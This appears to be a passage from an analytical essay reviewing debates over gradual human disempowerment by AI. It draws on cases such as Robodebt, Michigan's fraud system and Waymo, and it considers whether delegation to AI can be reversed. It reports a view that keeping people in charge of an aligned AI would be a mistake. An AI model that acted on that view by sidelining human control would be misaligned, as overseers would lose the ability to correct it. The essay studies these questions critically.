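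Their evidence supports the claim that organizations adopt new methods slowly better than the claim that they delegate decisions slowly. The old statistical models on their list already influence consequential decisions about people, and Robodebt needed only arithmetic. They also cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. This shows how badly a system can perform outside the laboratory, but the hospitals were using the tool before anyone knew how badly it performed.

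New Lines Institute (2026) supports them on the current state of the technology. It finds that benchmark scores have risen without matching gains in real-world reliability, and that even the most capable models are not safe to run unsupervised where failures cause harm. That conclusion is too broad for machine learning as a whole, given Waymo's record, but it fits the laboratory results on language-model agents.

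*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. If unreliability is what delays those effects, the delay ends once AI becomes reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for a longer delay because organizations need time to change how they work. AT&T's slow switch to dialling also illustrates this.

Kapoor and Narayanan limit their own argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Slow adoption protects jobs but doesn't prevent misuse, because attackers don't need to reorganize a company first. They can also tolerate many failed attempts, so low reliability is much less of an obstacle for them.

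According to the same essay, the journalist Derek Thompson finds the economy so far consistent with AI being an ordinary technology, with average GDP growth and unemployment below 5%. The growth figure is weak evidence against Kulveit and colleagues, who expect the economy to look healthy while people lose influence. Low unemployment is better evidence against them, because their argument begins with AI replacing workers.

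### Disputes over the scenario itself

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* raises the objection that handing decisions to AI could be a very good outcome if the AI is aligned, meaning it does what people want, because people are often selfish and incompetent and a better decision-maker could give them more effective control over their situation. On this view, keeping people in charge after AI has passed the human baseline would be a mistake.

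Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each system with its designer's intentions isn't enough, because every system can follow its instructions while the economy as a whole drifts away from what people need. A system's error rate also depends on whose standard is used. A system that refuses every claim its employer wants refused has an error rate of zero by the employer's standard, however many customers deserved to be paid. Mitchell and colleagues make a related point about training AI on users' approval, which they want developers to check against an independent measure of how well people are overseeing the system.

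*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also objects that gradual problems, unlike a sudden takeover, leave time to respond. How much time they leave depends on how visible the failures are. California acted against Waymo within days, whereas Michigan took nearly two years to switch off its automatic fraud findings and Australia took more than four to abandon income averaging. If AI does the work well and people lose only influence, there may be no failure to respond to. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms which profit from AI will use their money to shape policy. If the state supports people who have lost their incomes, those people come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

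Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out resistance, conflict and changes of course. This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss attempts to use the state against the market and argue that these can backfire. But they give little weight to open conflict, even though strikes and lawsuits changed the outcome for flight crews and Michigan's claimants.

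Jedlička also stresses that people act on what they believe about a technology. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to. Managers may likewise remove people because they think a system is reliable, as managers in Michigan did, and the public may force organizations to bring people back after one alarming failure, even if the system is safe on average. Actual error rates might therefore not predict when organizations remove people or bring them back.

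The assumption that people never regain lost influence depends less on the AI's reliability than on whether anyone could still do the work without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that what matters is whether people can reverse delegation in practice, whatever right they have to withdraw on paper. An organization may have the authority to switch a system off but be unable to because it has no workable alternative, a problem that worsens as people lose their skills. Independent backup systems, retained experts and rehearsed procedures for switching back all make it easier to stop.
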